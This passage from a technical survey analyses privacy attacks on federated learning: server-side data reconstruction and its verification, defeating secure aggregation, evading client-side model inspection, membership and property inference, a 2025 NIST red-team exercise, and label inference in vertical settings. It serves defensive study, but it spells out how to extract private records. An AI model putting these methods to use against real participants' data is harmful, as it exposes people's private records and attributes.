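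Earlier methods of checking reconstructed records work poorly on tabular data. SPEAR's check works only if the batch has fewer records than the data have features, so for a house sales dataset in the same study, which has 18 features, the batch can have at most 17 records. In 2023, Vero and colleagues proposed repeating an attack 10 to 30 times and trusting the quarter of the features that vary least between runs, which is slow and leaves the records incomplete.

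*No More Guessing* instead checks each strip by changing how much each record contributes. Suppose a strip contains (3, 5) and (1, 1), with contributions of 0.2 and 0.3. The server receives

0.2 × (3, 5) + 0.3 × (1, 1) = (0.9, 1.3)

For the next round, the server draws new random weights for the last layer, and the contributions become, say, 0.1 and 0.4. The same strip now gives (0.7, 0.9). This is not a multiple of (0.9, 1.3), so the strip must hold more than one record. If it had held only (3, 5), the server would have received (0.6, 1.0) and then (0.3, 0.5), which are multiples of each other.

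In the full attack, the server divides each strip into narrower ones and tests whether the old mixture is a combination of the new mixtures. The test passes if every narrower strip holds at most one record. If a narrower strip still holds two, their proportions will have changed and the test fails with probability 1. The proof assumes that no record in the strip is a combination of the others.

With the new attack, the server recovered all 2,048 census records in 11 rounds and had verified them all by the 12th, with no false records. The earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with an ideal ε that a real adversary would not know. On the house sales data, with ε set too large, the earlier attack never recovered more than about 1,000 records and produced around 420 false ones, while the new attack recovered every record. The new attack also recovers the value the model is learning to predict,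 such as a person's income, by finding the value that would have produced the observed gradient. On the motion data, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering every record.

The guarantee applies to a single step on the whole dataset. With several local steps, the parameters drift and the drift can look like a record. The researchers tested this with 1,024 census records, 30 attack rounds and a learning rate of 0.0001:

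| Local training | Correct records | False records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, batches of 128 | 560 | 18 |
| 5 passes, batches of 128 | 259 | 27 |
| 1 pass, batches of 512 | 804 | 182 |
| 5 passes, batches of 512 | 547 | 138 |

Up to a fifth of the "verified" records were false, so under FedAvg the check filters records but does not guarantee that they are real. The low learning rate also helped the attacker by keeping the drift small.

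### Reaching the data from a deeper layer

In most image models, the fully connected layers come near the end. Sorting records there gives the server only each image's activations, the earlier layers' outputs, and the server must still reconstruct the image from them. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed how to do this without adding a layer.

The difficulty is that many images could have produced the same activations. ReLU erases negative values, and there may be fewer activations than pixels. ARES chooses the simplest image that fits, using the fact that most images consist mainly of a few frequency patterns, which is also why JPEG files are small. Write h for the activations, α for the strengths of the patterns and Ψ for the matrix that turns them into an image. W and b are the weights and biases before the activation function, and μ allows for the way that function shrinks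 the signal. The server solves

minimise over α:  ‖α‖₁ + ‖h − μ(WΨα + b)‖₂

The first term favours images made of few patterns, and the second favours images that fit the activations. The server needs no sample of the clients' images, but it assumes that clients standardise their inputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

On ImageNet with a four-layer convolutional network, ARES scored 104.9 decibels with batches of 32 images, 90.7 with 64 and 41.6 with 256. Fowl and colleagues' method, restricted to the same unmodified architecture, scored between 14.9 and 16.6. The averages for large batches can be misleading. If a third of the images scored 100 and the rest scored 12, the average would be about 41, although most of the images would be unrecognisable.

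In a network with two fully connected layers, the second can separate records that the first left mixed. Gong and colleagues calculate that two layers of 1,024 neurons should recover over 80% of a batch of 384 records, and the recovery rates they measured were close to such predictions. They did not test networks as deep as those in common use.

With noise at ε = 10, ARES still scored about 20 decibels on batches of 32. Much weaker noise, combined with another defence, had stopped FedLeak, but the two papers may calibrate the noise differently.

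| Attack | What the server changes | What it must know | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowl and colleagues, 2021 | An added layer, or the parameters of an existing one | The distribution of one quantity, such as brightness | Most of 64 images in one round, or one image from 16,384 |
| Trap weights, 2021 | Parameters | Similar data for tuning | 2.2% of 4,096 records in 50 rounds |
| Diana and colleagues, 2025 | Parameters, over many rounds | The range of the features | 99.98% of 4,096 records in 50 rounds |
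| *No More Guessing*, 2026 | Parameters, over many rounds | The range of the features | All of 2,048 records in 11 rounds, verified in the 12th |
| ARES, 2026 | Parameters | That inputs are standardised and compressible | Over 80% of 384 records, by calculation |

In *FedCVESA* (Li, Zhang and Luo, 2026), the server alters the model and also adds a term to the chosen clients' training loss. This term rewards a match between certain parameters and the pixels of a private image, so training gradually writes the image into the model. The server excludes those parameters from averaging because other clients' updates would overwrite the image. In the standard test, the server stole one image each from 5 of the 10 clients. Five colour images of 32 × 32 pixels take up 15,360 of the model's 11.2 million parameters.

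This attack requires control of the client's training code, so it is closer to planting spyware than to analysing an update. Fowl and colleagues explicitly rule out such control. The server here also receives each target's parameters directly, so it could read the image from the upload without needing to protect it during averaging.

### Why secure aggregation is not enough

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but a server that designs the models can influence what their sum contains.

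If every client receives the same altered model, the sum of their gradients is the gradient of one large batch. Ten clients with 100 records each look like one client with 1,000, and the bins separate the records just as well. Fowl and colleagues conclude that, with secure aggregation, the server still obtains the records but doesn't learn whose they are. Diana and colleagues say the same of their attack. This protects people only if nothing in the records identifies them, such as a number plate in a photograph.

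The server can also send different models to different clients. In the earlier example with values of 5, 8 and 11, suppose the server sends clients 2 and 3 a model in which the relevant neuron never responds. Their entries become zero. The masks still cancel, but the total is now 5 instead of 24, which is client 1's value. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese described this approach in 2022. LOKI, a 2024 attack, extends it by making each client leak its data through a separate part of the model. Gong and colleagues combined ARES with LOKI's method in a simulation with ten clients under secure aggregation, and scored 53.7 decibels on 320 images and 51.9 on 640.

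Clients could compare the models they receive, but *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi et al., 2025) points out that this would not detect an altered model sent to everyone. Comparison also fails in systems where clients receive different models for good reasons, such as personalisation. Cryptographic proof that the server combined the last round's updates correctly would be stronger, but it takes a lot of computation.

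Their alternative is to reveal an entry of the sum only if at least t clients contributed a non-zero value to it:

1. Each client adds extra masks to its non-zero entries and reports which entries those are.
2. A small group of other users, called decryptors, count the contributors to each entry.
3. The decryptors release the masks for entries with at least t contributors and withhold the rest.

In the example above, only client 1 has a non-zero entry, so the server sees a random number instead of 5. Reporting a false count doesn't help the server, because the decryptors would then release masks that don't match the ones the clients added. If some clients might collude with the server, the decryptors raise the threshold by the number of possible colluders.

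With 256 clients and 5 million parameters, a tenth of which had extra masks, this added 1.6 seconds of computation for a user and 6 seconds for the server. Masking 40% of the parameters could increase a user's computation more than sixfold. Accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changed when all clients had similar data. It fell by up to 5 percentage points at thresholds of 20 and 30 when each client had only two of the ten digits, because fewer clients contributed to the same entries.

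Suimon and colleagues measured overhead and accuracy but did not test their protocol against an attack. They expect it to stop attacks of this kind, including Fowl and colleagues', but that seems too optimistic. When all clients receive the same binned model, many of them contribute to each of two neighbouring neurons. Both sums therefore pass the threshold, and the attacker can recover the private record from the difference between them. The threshold rule protects entries with few contributors, so it is much better suited to attacks that suppress the other clients' contributions.

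The protocol also reveals to the server and the decryptors which entries each client filled. Suimon and colleagues consider the resulting risk of reconstruction small and leave property inference to future work. But if the protocol were applied to a keyboard model's word parameters, it would reveal which words each person typed, information that ordinary secure aggregation hides.

### Whether clients would notice

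Both Du and colleagues and Guo and colleagues regard altered models as easy to notice. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that researchers long dismissed attacks like Fowl's as impractical for this reason, but say recent versions make changes that are hard to detect. They list defences for clients against such changes as an open problem.

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that no such attack can be both highly effective and stealthy. They note that standard software either rejects or ignores parameters for a layer that the client's model doesn't have. This defeats an added layer if the client already has its own copy of the architecture. It doesn't help in Fowl and colleagues' scenario, where an organisation submits its own model to a federated learning service and so chooses the architecture.

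Changed parameters can also leave traces. An attack that makes convolutional layers pass images through unchanged needs filters with one large entry and the rest near zero, which a client can quickly check for. A second test, from a 2024 paper by Garov and colleagues, is meant to detect a record that dominates the gradient. It divides the largest record's gradient norm by the sum of the others and treats a result above 1 as suspicious. For norms of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 3. Wang and Li found that this test misses Fowl and colleagues' attack, which leaves the ratio near zero because it separates many records instead of amplifying one. But anyone who inspected the added layer would see the same weights repeated for every neuron and biases that fall steadily from one neuron to the next.

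The hardest case is SEER, also from Garov and colleagues. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, so the changes look like the result of normal training. SEER can extract one image, such as the darkest, from a batch of 512 more than 90% of the time. Wang and Li attribute this success rate to batch normalisation, which lets the model respond to how an image compares with the rest of its batch. They argue that newer models mostly no longer use batch normalisation, and that without it the success rate could not exceed about 37%. They add that several local training steps would overwrite the server's changes.

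The point about local steps is stronger, since SEER already weakens after five rounds of ordinary FedSGD training. The other point is less reassuring because many image models still use batch normalisation, and an attack that stole an image from one batch in three would be a serious breach.

Wang and Li also built a detector. Before real training begins, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its own records and checks for abrupt changes in the mean, spread and largest value of the most exposed layers. The check took less than a second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. An honest model's anomaly score stayed below 4,000 throughout training, while the score reached about 98 billion under an attack that amplifies the gradient of one class.

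The result is clear, but the case is easy, because Garov and colleagues' ratio already detects the same attack, rising from 0.03 to infinity. The main results include no test of the detector against SEER, the attack for which a new detector is most needed, so they don't show that it detects every known attack.

The newest attacks don't settle the matter in Carletti and colleagues' favour either, because an attack can leave the architecture unchanged and still be easy to detect. ARES relies on pass-through filters, the pattern that the simplest check tests for. *No More Guessing* gives every neuron in the first layer identical weights. Its reproduction of Diana and colleagues' attack sets the biases of the last layer to 10³⁰, which any check for extreme values would flag. On present evidence, a client that inspects the model can easily spot the attacks that recover whole batches, while SEER,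 which is much harder to spot, recovers one image at a time.

Inspecting the model protects only clients whose software does it. A hospital can write its own inspection code or hire someone to write it. A phone user depends on the app, and in Gboard's case the company that runs the server also wrote the app.

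## Inferring membership and group properties

In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a record they already have was in the training data. This may be enough for an attacker interested in one particular person, without reconstructing anything. In property inference, the attacker looks for signs of a kind of data, such as photos of people wearing glasses, rather than starting from a particular record.

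### Why training records stand out

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records. Part of this improvement carries over to new records because the model has learned a general pattern, but the rest comes from adapting to peculiarities of individual training records. This overfitting leaves training records with lower losses than similar records the model has never seen.

The simplest test, which de Carvalho Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, credits to Yeom and colleagues, calls a record a member if its loss is below the average training loss. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a model trained on records A, B and C but not on D, E and F:

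| Record | In the training data | p | Loss | Answer at a threshold of 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.98 | 0.02 | Member |
| B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | Member |
| C | Yes | 0.70 | 0.36 | Non-member (wrong) |
| D | No | 0.90 | 0.11 | Member (wrong) |
| E | No | 0.60 | 0.51 | Non-member |
| F | No | 0.30 | 1.20 | Non-member |

The test gets four of the six right. It fails on D because any decent model would classify that record correctly.

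LiRA, an attack by Carlini and colleagues, corrects for this by comparing the target model with reference models. If models trained without D also give it a probability of 0.90, its low loss is no evidence of membership. If models trained without B give it only 0.40, the target's 0.95 is strong evidence. The correction is demanding because the attacker has to train the reference models on similar data. *Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks for Privacy Measurement in Federated Learning* (2026) trains 32 models on different random parts of a set of aerial images and uses the other 31 as references for each one.

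Carlini and colleagues also argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk. An attack that does little better than guessing overall might still identify a few people with near certainty. They prefer to report the share of members that an attack correctly identifies when it mislabels very few non-members, say 1%, as members.

### What an attacker gains by watching training

The loss test requires only the finished model, but an attacker inside a federation can also see gradients and every earlier version of the model, as Bai, Hu and colleagues point out in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024). They divide federated membership attacks into those that use the updates and those that use trends in the model's outputs.

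An update can reveal membership because each record contributes its own gradient to it. The server can compute the gradient gᵣ of the record it is testing, because it has both the record and wₜ. In FedSGD, if the tested record is one of the client's nₖ records, the inner product of the client's update gₖ and gᵣ is

⟨gₖ, gᵣ⟩ = ‖gᵣ‖² / nₖ + (1/nₖ) Σᵢ≠ᵣ ⟨gᵢ, gᵣ⟩

If the client doesn't hold the record, the first term is missing. With ‖gᵣ‖² = 4, this term is 0.4 for a client with 10 records but only 0.004 for one with 1,000, so ordinary variation in the other terms can easily hide it.

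Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used a simpler signal, the non-zero entries of another participant's gradient. Their attacker was one of two participants, so it could obtain the other's exact gradient by subtracting its own contribution. As in the keyboard example, the non-zero entries show which words were in the batch, or which places if the model is trained on locations. The attacker checks whether these include every word or place in the record whose membership it is testing.

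This test never misses a member, but larger batches produce longer word lists, which are more likely to contain every word of a record that isn't in the batch. On Yelp health care reviews, 92% of the records that the attacker called members really were members at a batch size of 32, compared with 75% at 128 and 62% at 512. On the location histories of Foursquare users in New York, the figure fell from 99% at a batch size of 100 to 62% at 2,000. If the tests included equal numbers of members and non-members, calling every record a member would be right 50% of the time, so the attack was little better than that on the largest batches.

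Melis and colleagues also tried limiting the location model to popular places. With only the 1,000 most popular places, the attacker's precision dropped to 52%, but the model did no better than guessing at its own task, predicting users' gender.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes a more general attack, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr published in 2019. The attacker runs the record through each version of the model that it receives from a client, and collects the loss and each layer's output and gradient. At the end of training, a neural network uses these measurements to predict whether the record was in the training data. The attack works on any type of model but requires individual updates, so secure aggregation defeats it.

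Nasr and colleagues found that the attack can work much better if the attacker also interferes with training. For example, an attacker can increase the shared model's error on the record. If a client holds that record, the client's training tends to bring the error back down.

Attacks that learn from examples also need records whose membership the attacker already knows. *Cronus* (2019) models a strong attacker who knows half of the victim's records and has an equal number of non-member records. An attacker is unlikely to know this much about a hospital's patients, though a former employee might.

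Newer attacks track the record's loss or the model's confidence across training rounds. Suppose an easy non-member and a difficult member both start with a loss of 2.30 and end at 0.10, so their final losses don't distinguish them. After ten rounds, the non-member may already be at 0.15 while the member is still at 1.20. The member's loss keeps falling after the model has learned the general pattern, which suggests that the model is fitting that record. According to *United We Defend* (2026), such attacks outperform those that use updates. One of them, FedMIA, adapts LiRA to combine losses and gradient sizes from many rounds.

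Tracking the loss requires only the successive global models, which every participating client receives even under secure aggregation. But a global model reflects every participant's data, so, as *Cronus* notes, an attack on the combined update shows only that some participant holds the record. If all the participants are clinics for the same disease, this is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

### Properties of one participant's data

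Melis and colleagues' second attack infers properties that have nothing to do with the model's task. The attacker needs its own data, labelled by whether they have the property, and proceeds as follows:

1. In each round, it computes gradients of the current model on batches with the property and batches without it.
2. It trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
3. It subtracts its own contribution from the change in the global model.
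4. It gives the remainder to the classifier.

In one test, two participants trained a model to recognise gender in photos. One of them, the attacker, could tell which of the other's batches consisted of photos of Black people. The attack's AUC was 1.0, although race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data. For eyeglasses, the AUC was 0.94. The model's lower layers had learned to separate photos by such traits even though the task didn't require it.

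The attacker could also recognise individuals. For three of the five people tested, the AUC exceeded 0.8 when half the photos in a batch showed that person. For every Yelp reviewer tested, it exceeded 0.95 when that reviewer had written 30% of the batch. By tracking the classifier's score, the attacker could see when someone's photos entered and left the training data. If someone's photos appeared just after a participant returned from a trip, this might reveal who went along.

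Property inference doesn't depend on overfitting. On a model that classified the sentiment of student reviews and did well on new ones, the attack inferred reviewers' gender with an AUC of 0.98 after only two passes over the data. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that randomly switches off neurons, helped the attacker. When Melis and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 10% to 90%, the AUC for inferring where the reviewers came from rose from 0.94 to 0.99.

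A useful model must reveal something about the population its data came from. For example, a hospital model that shows a drug often causes dizziness reveals a fact about everyone who takes the drug, including people whose hospitals never took part in the training. Melis and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker breaches privacy only by learning more about the training records than about other members of the same class. By this standard, Hitaj and colleagues' attack does not breach privacy when it produces a generic female face from a gender classifier.

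One way to draw the line is to ask whether the attacker would have learned the same thing if the participant had stayed out. The attacker would still have learned the drug's side effect, but not the share of one hospital's patients who are addicted to opioids. The line is less clear in a small federation, because a pattern in the pooled records of four hospitals may come mostly from one of them.

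Participant-level differential privacy limits how much the trained model can change when all of one participant's data is added or removed, so it limits property inference, which record-level privacy does not. When Melis and colleagues used it to train a gender classifier with up to 30 participants, the model never converged. They believe the method needs at least thousands of participants, far more than a typical federation of hospitals has.

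They also tested an active attacker that trains the shared model to recognise the property as a second task. They still call this attacker honest-but-curious because every message it sends has the correct form. By the stricter definition, the attacker is malicious because the protocol doesn't include a second task.

### What the sum of updates reveals

Secure aggregation hides the individual messages. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), a membership attack had a precision of roughly 60% to 70% on unprotected client models and about 50% on masked ones. But the test did not cover the sum of the client models, which the server obtains in every round.

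Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, measured how much the sum reveals by its mutual information with one client's update, meaning the number of bits that one tells you about the other. For FedSGD with N clients and batches of size B, they prove that

leakage per round ≤ C d* / ((N − 1) B) + (d*/2) log(N / (N − 1))

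Here d* is the number of independent directions in which the gradients vary, and C depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both terms of the limit shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of clients that don't collude with the server. The limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and its assumptions exclude common networks with ReLU activations.

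Experiments with 2 to 50 clients agreed with the formula. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32, the leakage in a round could fall below 2% of the information in a batch of MNIST digits and below 5% for CIFAR-10. Such small percentages don't rule out membership inference. Elkordy and colleagues estimate that a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of a batch of 32 is about 2,200 bits. The answer to a membership question is only one bit, though the leaked bits may not include it.

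*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) looks at the worst case instead. The server follows the protocol, sees the sum of the clients' updates from a single round, and must decide which of two candidate updates a client sent. It simulates training to learn what the other clients' updates usually add up to, subtracts each candidate from the sum, and picks the one that leaves the more plausible remainder.

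Each parameter provides only weak evidence, because the other clients' values vary a lot. But a model has many parameters, and the evidence accumulates. If d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients, the distance between the two most distinguishable updates, measured in standard deviations of the other clients' sum, is at least about

Δ = 2 √(d/n)

If the server's false positive and false negative rates are equal, its error rate is Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For 210 parameters and 89 other clients, Δ is 3.1 and the error rate is 6%. For 7,850 parameters and the same number of clients, the error rate is practically zero. Keeping it at 31% or more for a model of that size would require at least 31,400 other clients, and most models are far larger.

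The experiments supported this. On census data with a model of 210 parameters, both error rates could be as low as 0.5%, and increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 improved privacy only marginally. The larger model, for handwritten digits, gave even lower error rates.

Ngo and colleagues call this membership inference, but the "member" is a client's whole update, not one person's record. The server also compares the two updates, out of thousands simulated, that are easiest to tell apart. The result shows that secure aggregation gives no strong worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that a server could usually find an ordinary patient's record in the sum. Elkordy and colleagues could reach a more favourable conclusion because they used mutual information, which, as *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) points out, measures average leakage and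 gives no worst-case guarantee.

Kerkouche and colleagues come closer to a practical attack. Their server follows the protocol, combines the sums from many rounds, and works out which clients hold a particular record. It uses data similar to the clients' to find a score, a weighted sum of an update's entries, that is high when the record is present and low otherwise. Because the score is linear, the score of a sum of updates equals the sum of their scores.

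Suppose the server observes these totals in three rounds:

| Clients in the round | Total score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 |

Solving the three equations gives scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.0, so client 2 has the record. In practice, a client's score changes from round to round, and the server looks for the most likely combination. Kerkouche and colleagues solve the equations only for the score, whereas the 2021 attack by Lam and colleagues solves similar equations for every entry of the update, so many small errors can build up.

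They tested this with 50 clients, five of which held the target record. Ten clients took part in each round. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of named clients that held the record with the share of holders found. Naming all 50 clients would score 18%. In two of the membership tests, the attack peaked at 79% and 86%. Each sum reveals most early in training, when gradients are large, but the attack generally improved as the server collected more rounds. The attack became less accurate as clients held more data. In several tests on small colour images, each client had only 25 or 50 images, far fewer records than a hospital would have.

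More clients also make this attack harder. Kerkouche and colleagues used the same method to find clients that were sabotaging training. In that test, the F1 score of the approach based on Lam's fell from 100% with 50 clients to 69% with 100 and 21% with 200, and its scores for inferring membership fell similarly. Their own method's scores fell less, but it needs roughly twice as many rounds as there are clients, or about two million for a million phones. Ten hospitals would need about 20 rounds, which they could complete in an afternoon.

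The success of property inference from summed updates depends heavily on the property. When only one honest participant had relevant photos, Melis and colleagues' attack still had an AUC of around 0.8 with 12 participants, but the AUC declined as more joined. When the attack was used to identify review authors, the AUC remained high for many of them even with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words. Under FedAvg, the attack detected two people's faces in federations of three and five participants but failed to detect two other people's.

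Nearly all of these attacks require additional knowledge, but some don't take many rounds. Ngo and colleagues' server needs one round, and the word test can find a record in a single batch. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still lists membership and property inference as attacks that require both additional knowledge and many rounds, much as Lyu and colleagues did in 2020. The servers and clients in all of these attacks follow the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation however many clients take part.

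### The 2025 NIST genomics exercise

Researchers usually test membership attacks on data they have divided themselves. In 2025, NIST ran a red-team exercise in which participants attacked models without knowing the answers. De Carvalho Bertoli had the best overall results in the membership track.

Four clients had each trained a neural network to predict the colour of a soybean's seed coat from 125,767 gene variants. There were four possible colours. NIST provided three versions of each client's model: one without differential privacy, one with ε = 200 and one with ε = 10. The attacker played the server, and could submit any record to a client's model and see the probabilities it returned. It could not see the parameters or gradients. It also had three sets of records:

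- "relevant" records, between 23 and 95 per client, which might or might not be in the training data;
- "external" records, between 20 and 83 per client, which were certainly not in it;
- 73 "challenge" records, each of which the attacker had to assign to a client or to none.

Client 4 colluded with the server, so the attacker knew exactly which records that client had used.

The attack by de Carvalho Bertoli had two stages. In the first, seven standard classifiers learned to distinguish relevant records from external ones by the model's outputs. Relevance was a rough substitute for membership, since only 13 of client 4's 23 relevant records were members. In the second stage, another classifier learned from client 4's known members how to combine the seven classifiers' results with an eighth measurement, the record's loss. The attacker adjusted this classifier for each other client using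 that client's external records.

| | No differential privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage attack | 53.42% | 38.36% | 24.66% |
| Best other entry in the table | 30.14% | 28.77% | 27.40% |
| Random assignment | About 26% | About 26% | About 26% |

Out of 73 records, the two-stage attack got 39 right without differential privacy, 28 at ε = 200 and 18 at ε = 10. Without differential privacy, its lead over the next-best entry, a simpler method by the same researcher, is statistically significant. Its seven-record lead at ε = 200 is not statistically significant, but its score is better than chance, since random assignment would get 28 or more right less than 2% of the time. At ε = 10, no method did clearly better than guessing.

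A separate test on client 4 measured how many of its 13 members each attack could find. The comparison was with a simplified version of LiRA that uses only the loss:

| Version of the model | False accusations allowed | Two-stage attack | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 1 of 103 | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| No differential privacy | 3 of 103 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ε = 200 | 1 of 103 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
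| ε = 200 | 3 of 103 | 5 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| ε = 10 | 3 of 103 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

Without protection, the simple loss test worked better than combining several signals when the attacker was allowed only one mistake. At ε = 200, the combined signals still exposed a few members that the loss alone missed. Each member counts for almost 8 percentage points, so these figures are evidence that some leakage remains, but they do not measure it precisely. The attack's cross-validated accuracy of 90.8% on client 4 is even less informative, because 103 of the 116 records are non-members and labeling every record "non-member" would be 88.8% accurate.

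The conditions favoured the attacker. The clients trained for 100 passes over small datasets with a very large number of features, which encourages overfitting. The server also had each client's individual model, which secure aggregation would have hidden.

In the classification scheme, the exercise looks like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adversary and victims | The server, with help from client 4, against clients 1 to 3 |
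| Objective | Which client, if any, trained on a given record |
| Conduct | "Malicious" in the exercise, but honest-but-curious by its actions |
| Algorithm | Convolutional neural network for four classes |
| Privacy vulnerability | The output probabilities of each client's trained model |
| Local training | 100 passes |
| Phase | After local training, by querying the trained models |
| Auxiliary requirement | Relevant and external records, client 4's membership list |

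De Carvalho Bertoli describes the server as malicious, but it only submits queries and analyses the answers, without altering a model or disrupting training. Collusion alone doesn't show that a participant is malicious either, since Elkordy and colleagues allow honest-but-curious participants to collude. Checking the server's models for tampering would not prevent this attack, although the label "malicious" might suggest that it would.

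### How much differential privacy helps

The definition of differential privacy directly limits any membership test. If S is the set of results for which the attacker answers "member", then

share of members found ≤ exp(ε) × share of non-members accused + δ

Under this formula, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can find at most about 2.7% of members at ε = 1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 10, the right-hand side exceeds 100%, so the formula sets no limit, and a better attack might succeed where both of these failed. The guarantee is even weaker at ε = 200, yet training with that setting coincided with a large drop in the attack's score.

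Noise may not have caused the whole drop. The models with differential privacy also used a different normalisation method and optimiser from the unprotected model, and either change could have affected how closely the models fitted their training records.

The protection also reduced accuracy. In a simulation of ordinary federated training over 50 rounds, de Carvalho Bertoli found that the model without differential privacy predicted seed colour correctly about 93% of the time. At ε = 200, accuracy was 80% to 85%, depending on the number of local passes. At ε = 10, it was between 16% and 47%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model that has learned almost nothing can reveal little about its training data, so the exercise doesn't show that ε = 10 can protect a useful model. The simulation divided the data evenly between clients, and real federations with uneven data would probably do worse.

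The trade-off can be much better with a very large number of users, as in Google's keyboard models. For small federations, the review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports on another option, knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs instead of directly from the private records. It typically reduces the accuracy of membership attacks to between 50% and 55%, with only small changes in the model's own accuracy. Unlike differential privacy, it offers no guarantee against attacks that nobody has tried, and an attacker could still identify a few people with confidence even if the attack's average accuracy is near 50%.

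## Inferring labels and features in vertical federated learning

Membership is rarely secret in vertical federated learning, because the parties match their records before training. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) note in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, both sides also know which people are in every batch. Each side lacks the other's information about those people. In their example, a media platform shows a company's advertisements to its users. The platform knows what its users watch, but only the company knows who later bought the product.

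Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, describe backdoor attacks, in which a participant plants a hidden trigger that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. A participant without labels generally has to infer them first.

### Labels from the gradient for each record

The label-holding party A returns the gradient dᴮ to the feature-holding party B, with one row for each person in the batch. How easily B can infer a label from a row depends on what A does with B's output.

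Direct label inference works when A has no trainable top model and only applies a softmax function to the sum of the two parties' scores for each class. The gradient then reveals the label in the same way that it reveals a single record's label in horizontal training. Its entry for the true class is that class's predicted probability minus 1, and every other entry is the predicted probability of its own class.

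Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second class is the true one. B receives (0.2, −0.5, 0.3), and the negative entry identifies the true class.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues recovered every training label in six datasets this way (*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, 2022). Rounding the gradients barely protected the labels, because it seldom changes a sign. On CIFAR-10, the attack was still 98% accurate after mild rounding. Noise can flip signs, and a moderate amount cut the attack's accuracy to 49% while the joint model stayed 83% accurate. A trainable top model removes the weakness, because the entries of dᴮ no longer correspond to classes.

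Labels can still leak through such a top model. For a yes-or-no task, each row of the gradient is

dᴮ = (p − y) ∇h

As before, p is the predicted probability of "yes" and y is the true label, 1 or 0. The second factor, ∇h, describes how A's score for "yes" changes with B's output. Take four users of the media platform, one of whom bought the product:

| User | Bought | p | p − y | ∇h | dᴮ, which B sees | Length of dᴮ |
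|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | (1, 2) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 |
| 2 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | (2, 1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.45 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.2 | −0.8 | (1, 1) | (−0.8, −0.8) | 1.13 |
| 4 | No | 0.3 | 0.3 | (1, 1) | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.42 |

Norm scoring ranks people by the length of their row, and the buyer's row is by far the longest. The method works because the classes are imbalanced. If 5% of users buy and a barely trained model gives everyone a probability of 0.05, then p − y is 0.95 in size for buyers and 0.05 for everyone else, so buyers' rows are about 19 times as long. If half of all users bought, both sizes would be 0.5, and row length would not distinguish buyers from non-buyers. Li and colleagues add that "yes" is often harder to predict. People with no interest in a product never buy it, but interested people buy it only some of the time, so the model is seldom confident about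 a buyer.

Kang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Leakage is in percentage points of AUC, with a maximum of 50:

| Data | Ratio of "yes" to "no" | Leakage from norm scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types, from sensors | 1 : 1 | 5.6 |
| Web photos, "balanced" version | 1 : 2 | 17.7 |
| Breast tissue images | 1 : 2.5 | 33.3 |
| Credit card defaults | 1 : 4 | 46.9 |
| Web photos, imbalanced version | 1 : 9 | 36.9 |
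| Clicks on advertisements (Criteo) | 1 : 16 | 49.9 |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the vehicle and credit models were logistic regressions and the rest were hetero neural networks. The two sets of web photos are the fairest comparison, since they come from the same collection and used the same kind of model. Leakage was roughly twice as high in the set where "yes" was rarer.

Direction scoring leaked the full 50 points on all six datasets. The buyer's row in the table of users points the opposite way from the others because p − y is negative only for "yes". The method works only if the ∇h vectors point in broadly the same direction for everyone, which they did in Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues attribute this shared direction to activation functions whose slopes are never negative, but that can't be the whole reason, because the weights between layers can be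 negative.

To turn directions into labels, B has to know which direction means "yes". Li and colleagues tested an attacker who already has the gradient of one "yes" record, an assumption they describe as deliberately pessimistic. A real attacker could instead count how many gradients point each way. If "yes" is the rarer answer, the records in the larger group are "no". For a disease or a purchase, B can usually guess which answer is rarer without seeing any data.

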